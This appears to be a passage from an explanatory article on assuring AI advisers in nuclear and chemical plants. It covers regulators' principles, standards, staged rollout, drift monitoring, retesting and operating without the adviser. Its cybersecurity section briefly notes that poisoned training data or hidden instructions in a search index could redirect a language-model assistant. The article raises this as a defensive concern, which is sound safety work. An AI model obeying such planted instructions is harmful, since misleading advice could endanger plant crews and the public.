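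The last aim needs a much stronger safety case than the first. Suppose a temperature must stay below 330 °C and normally runs at 320 °C. A disturbance that adds 6 degrees leaves the plant within the limit even if the detector misses it. If operators rely on the detector to justify running at 326 °C, the same missed disturbance takes the temperature to 332 °C. The detector and its error rate are the same in both cases, but at 326 °C the margin is too small to absorb the disturbance.

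Participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards, the controls that prevent the diversion of nuclear material. They examined it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They thought the detector could be very useful but found it was still hard to justify technically.

One problem was explainability. Participants wanted AI systems to produce explanations that a reviewer could measure and audit, but concluded that explanations alone would not be enough where failure could seriously affect safety, which is consistent with the limits of feature attributions. For these uses, they also wanted safeguards that would still work if the AI failed. For example, a physical model or a set of fixed rules could check the AI's output, or the AI could serve as a second opinion on a conventional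 analysis.

The other problem was the data, which participants wanted to be good, representative and independently checked, with a record of where it came from. A plant may have decades of sensor records and still lack this evidence, for example if nobody recorded when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Participants also proposed tight boundaries to stop the software from being used outside the conditions it was trained for.

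NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists the work that participants thought the industry still had to do:

- standards for verifying and validating AI
- clearer practical boundaries for its use
- ways to manage the remaining risk with other safeguards
- training for AI developers and plant staff
- common labels and categories for data

Plants already have standards for software and control rooms, but the first item suggests that reviewers still lack an agreed way to check an AI component. Participants also noted that if regulators could see live plant data, people might expect them to act on it, and legal responsibility could shift away from the operator.

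The exercise did not test a working detector or measure error rates. Its findings help a plant work out what reviewers will ask, but the plant still has to find out whether its own system can meet those demands. Further RegLab exercises will run until August 2027.

### What nuclear regulators expect

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator's approval of a system does not bind the others.

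One of the regulators' examples is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. No standard deals specifically with such a system. The regulators would expect the plant to collect the standards that do apply, such as those for control rooms, software and safety classification, and then look for gaps that AI creates. For each gap, the plant would need a way to manage the remaining risk. One way could be to check the AI system's output with a rule-based system, because existing standards fully apply to rule-based systems of this kind.

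The three regulators wrote that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The zero-failure formula is consistent with this, because it needs representative tests, and a plant can hardly show that it has them for a complex model. The regulators thought testing alone could not give significant assurance of most AI systems, so they looked to the design around the AI, such as conventional software that limits its inputs and outputs.

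The paper sorts AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. Where failure is serious, it matters whether people have time to check the output before anyone acts on it. A leak that leaves 50 minutes allows a proper check, but an accident that needs action within one minute may not. The same advisory system can therefore work almost like an autonomous one in a fast accident, even though it sends no commands.

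The regulators also warned about indirect harm. In their example, an AI system uses a turbine's maintenance records to recommend less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and makes the safety systems operate more often than they should. A safety case limited to the turbine would leave out these effects on the reactor and its safety systems.

Bye argues that the requirements for verifying and validating a complete system should not depend on the technology inside it. The three regulators think that many existing checks may be inadequate to find all the errors in an AI system. Both can be right, because a plant can keep the same safety requirements but need new methods to show that an AI system meets them.

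The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined its regulations and more than 500 Regulatory Guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. In October 2024 it reported that this framework was "generally sufficient" for AI, although some areas might need clarification or more guidance. A US plant therefore has to justify an AI adviser under rules written for other technology.

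The NRC held its seventh workshop on AI on 15 September 2026. It had announced in *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* that it would give updates on regulatory considerations and research. In November 2026, the agency revised its main page on AI, which now refers to AI as "super intelligence". The page repeats the 2024 conclusion and announces no new requirement for AI in plants.

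NRC research slides from May 2026 suggest how closely the agency's staff might examine a system. The slides cover condition monitoring, which tracks the health of equipment, and describe four factors: how important the equipment is to risk, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a failure would lead to, and how proven the technology is. By these factors, a new diagnostic model for an emergency pump would receive far more attention than a proven display of a fan's vibration.

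The NRC has also tried out a review of a machine-learning safety application. Argonne prepared a mock submission, and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The Argonne team included the developers who connected PRO-AID to GPT-4.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned research on AI in nuclear operations, including NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). According to ONR's summary, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but they thought that plants could use AI for many purposes alongside other technology. ONR adds that it now sees signs that a suitable overall design could make some AI systems safe enough to justify.

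The IAEA's 2025 report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, is a broader introduction. ONR says it covers current uses, data, explainability, the human interface and the management of AI from design to retirement. In April 2026, the IAEA was still preparing a separate document on safety and security. A plant can use the 2025 report to plan its work, but it needs more specific standards to set pass criteria.

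### Rules for process plants

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. It covers the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state, and applies from the first hazard study to later modifications. Regulators often use it to judge whether a plant has done enough, although it is not a law.

An advisory system that sends no commands is not an automatic safety system, so most of IEC 61511 does not apply to it directly. The plant still has to show that the advisory system cannot interfere with the safety system through a shared network or controller. If an operator follows its advice to bypass a trip, the standard's restrictions on bypasses still apply.

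Management of change is the formal review of a modification before it takes effect. The US process safety rule requires it at plants that hold more than specified amounts of hazardous chemicals. The plant must describe the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and any new operating procedures. It must also train the affected staff before start-up. The European Union's Seveso III directive also requires major-hazard sites to manage modifications.

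Installing an adviser clearly calls for such a review, but a supplier's overnight model update is easier to overlook because it involves no physical change to the plant. Written procedures should therefore list changes to models, prompts, alarm thresholds and document collections as modifications.

The EU AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It names automation bias as something that people overseeing a system should understand. High-risk AI includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

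Chemical manufacturing is not on that list, so an ordinary chemical plant does not fall into this category, however dangerous its process. A nuclear power station supplies electricity, so its AI safety components plausibly fall into the category. A chemical site that runs a public heating network might also have to comply for that network.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a chemical plant can also come under the high-risk rules if it serves as a safety component of certain products, such as pressure equipment, and the product needs approval from an outside body. AI inside a pressure vessel's certified safety device could qualify. A separate program that advises operators about the vessel probably would not, unless it formed part of the approved product.

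Whether an adviser counts as a safety component is also open to argument. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text on critical infrastructure describes systems that directly protect people or equipment, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A leak adviser at a waterworks closely resembles that example, but a program that searches old maintenance reports does not.

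The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, plants must still meet their existing safety duties.

### Introducing the system in stages

Nuclear and chemical plants can both start with parallel running, a trial on live data in which operators do not see the system's advice. Engineers compare each hidden message with the control room log and find out what was happening in the plant. This tests the sensors, network and software under real conditions without letting wrong advice affect the crew.

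Parallel running gives better evidence about false alarms than about missed faults. If the adviser runs for 90 days without a false alarm, the 95 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/90 a day, or one a month. But if no leak occurs in those 90 days, engineers can't tell from the trial whether the adviser would have detected one. They can get some of this evidence by adding small drain tests or replaying old upsets.

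The plant also needs a rule for when the hidden system detects a real fault before the crew does. An engineer should check the system's message and telephone the control room if the fault could be serious. The trial record should mark that event, because the crew had help in responding to it.

In the next stage, operators see the advice beside their existing alarms, perhaps with a second person checking each recommendation. ONR suggests stricter controls during early operation, when the reliability of an AI component is uncertain. The plant can relax some of these controls as evidence accumulates, but only if the original design allowed for this. The plant should also decide in advance what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, because otherwise a few uneventful months may seem sufficient.

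The Swiss nuclear plant Beznau introduced Westinghouse's computerised procedure system, COMPRO, gradually. Crews trained with it from 1997, and it was approved in 2000. Those three years gave crews time to learn the system before they relied on it in the plant. COMPRO reads plant data and evaluates procedure steps, but the crew takes the control actions. Engineers could compare its output with the approved procedures, which is harder to do for a system that diagnoses unfamiliar faults.

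The oil company Chevron has used an expert-system adviser for its operators. Refineries do not normally need a regulator's approval for each piece of advisory software, so the company's own hazard studies and change reviews matter more. Both systems worked from written procedures or rules that engineers can read. Their use in real plants is therefore weak evidence for using a neural network or a language model, although it makes sense to introduce those in stages too.

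### Limits that switch the system off

The safety case covers only certain operating conditions, and separate conventional software can restrict the adviser to them. For the tank, this software could withhold the adviser's output during start-up, when a sensor has failed, when readings are more than ten seconds old, or when the flow is outside the range used in testing. The screen should then show why the adviser is unavailable, because an operator could take an empty panel as a sign that all is well.

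Limits on single readings are not enough, so the software should also check the whole pattern, for example with the Mahalanobis distance.

Serious accidents push readings outside the normal range, so these limits may cause the adviser to switch itself off just when the crew would most like help. If the plant widens the limits to keep the adviser running, it must test the adviser in the wider range. If it keeps them narrow, it can't claim in its safety case that the adviser has any benefit in severe accidents.

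### Checking for drift

CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish two ways a model can become out of date. Data drift is distribution shift that develops in service, for example because the plant now often runs at reduced power. In model drift, the model no longer describes the process correctly, perhaps because a worn heat exchanger has changed the relationship between flow and temperature.

Engineers can't wait for missed faults to reveal drift, because faults are too rare. They can instead look for slow changes in the inputs and in the residuals. Suppose the hourly residual for a sound tank varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.7 kilograms a second. If a flow meter drifts by 0.3, one hourly value will not show it. The average of the 168 values in a week is much steadier:

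0.7 / √168 ≈ 0.05 kilograms a second

A shift of 0.3 is about six times that figure, so it stands out. The calculation assumes the hourly values vary independently. If they tend to stay high or low for days, engineers will need a longer record.

The same shift could also come from a real leak of 0.3 kilograms a second, which would lose about 26 tonnes of water a day. Someone therefore has to find the cause before adjusting the adviser. Software that retrained itself on recent data could learn to treat the leak as normal. A fixed model, updated only after review, is safer here, even if it is out of date for a few weeks.

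Operators' responses to the system's advice are also worth tracking. A rise in rejected advice may mean the model has become less accurate. If operators stop rejecting advice altogether, they may no longer be checking it.

### Retesting after changes

Not every change requires a complete new validation, but somebody has to decide what each change could affect. ONR recommends an impact assessment that considers the inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour and any safety functions that depend on it. For the tank adviser, the plant might use a table like this one:

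| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Same type of flow meter, newly calibrated | Compare its readings with the old meter's and check the residual |
| Different type of flow meter | Also repeat the tests with noisy, frozen and missing readings |
| New pump or altered pipework | Check the equations, repeat the simulated leaks and run in parallel again |
| Retrained fault classifier | Repeat all fault tests, including those with unfamiliar faults |
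| New language model or search index | Repeat the full set of questions and compare the answers one by one |
| New screen layout | Repeat the trials with operators, including wrong advice |
| Use on a second tank | Review the whole safety case |

The last row applies even if the two tanks look alike. ONR's participants concluded that an AI system needs a fresh assessment when it is moved to a new application, because its performance can depend on details of the original application. Lessons from the first tank can still make the second assessment quicker.

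A US nuclear plant's licensee also has to decide whether it may make the change without prior NRC approval. 10 CFR 50.59 requires that approval if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident analysed in the plant's safety report. An adviser that can lead operators to start such an accident should therefore get more than a routine software review.

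Suppliers can make change control difficult. They may refuse to reveal training data or model details, which they regard as trade secrets, and they may update a component that other products share. ONR points out that the company operating the plant remains legally accountable whatever its contract says. The company therefore needs staff who can question the supplier's evidence, and a contract that guarantees access to test results and notice of updates. It should obtain these terms before buying the system, while it can still choose another supplier.

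### Cybersecurity

A one-way data link can send plant readings to the adviser while blocking commands in the other direction. This protects the controls, but an attacker who changes the adviser's output could still mislead the operators. The advice therefore needs protection too, and operators need instruments whose readings do not pass through the same computer.

Attackers can also target a model through its data. The three regulators warned that altered training data could change an AI system's behaviour. If the system is a language-model assistant, a document in its search index could also contain hidden instructions for the model. ONR wants plants to keep a reliable record of where all outside data, models and software come from, and to treat supplier security as a continuing task.

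Security and validation can conflict because engineers want to keep the tested version unchanged, but leaving a known security weakness in place may be dangerous. A short set of regression tests, prepared in advance, would let the plant install an urgent patch within hours or days. If the patch fails those tests, the plant can disconnect the adviser until the supplier corrects the patch.

### Operating without the system

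A plant that takes no credit for the adviser in its safety case can operate without it for as long as necessary. But once the plant has removed old displays or reduced the crew, it needs a limit on how long the adviser can be unavailable and a plan to bring back staff or reduce the workload. ONR also wants safety cases to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff skills over the short and long term.

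Average figures can hide this problem. Take the illustrative adviser with a joint error probability of 0.049, and suppose the crew's unaided error probability has risen to 0.20 through lack of practice. If the adviser is out of service 2 percent of the time, the average is:

0.98 × 0.049 + 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 0.052

The average hardly changes, but the crew is four times as likely to make an error during the outages, which add up to about 175 hours a year. The plant should therefore set a separate limit for the crew's unaided performance and check it in the yearly simulator exercises.

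The calculation also assumes that accidents and outages are unrelated, but a power failure could both disturb the plant and shut down the adviser's server. Some exercises should therefore begin with the adviser working and switch it off partway through the accident, so the crew has to find its place in the paper procedure and continue from there. Before the crew uses the adviser again, someone should confirm that it is receiving current data and has not kept a diagnosis from before the failure.
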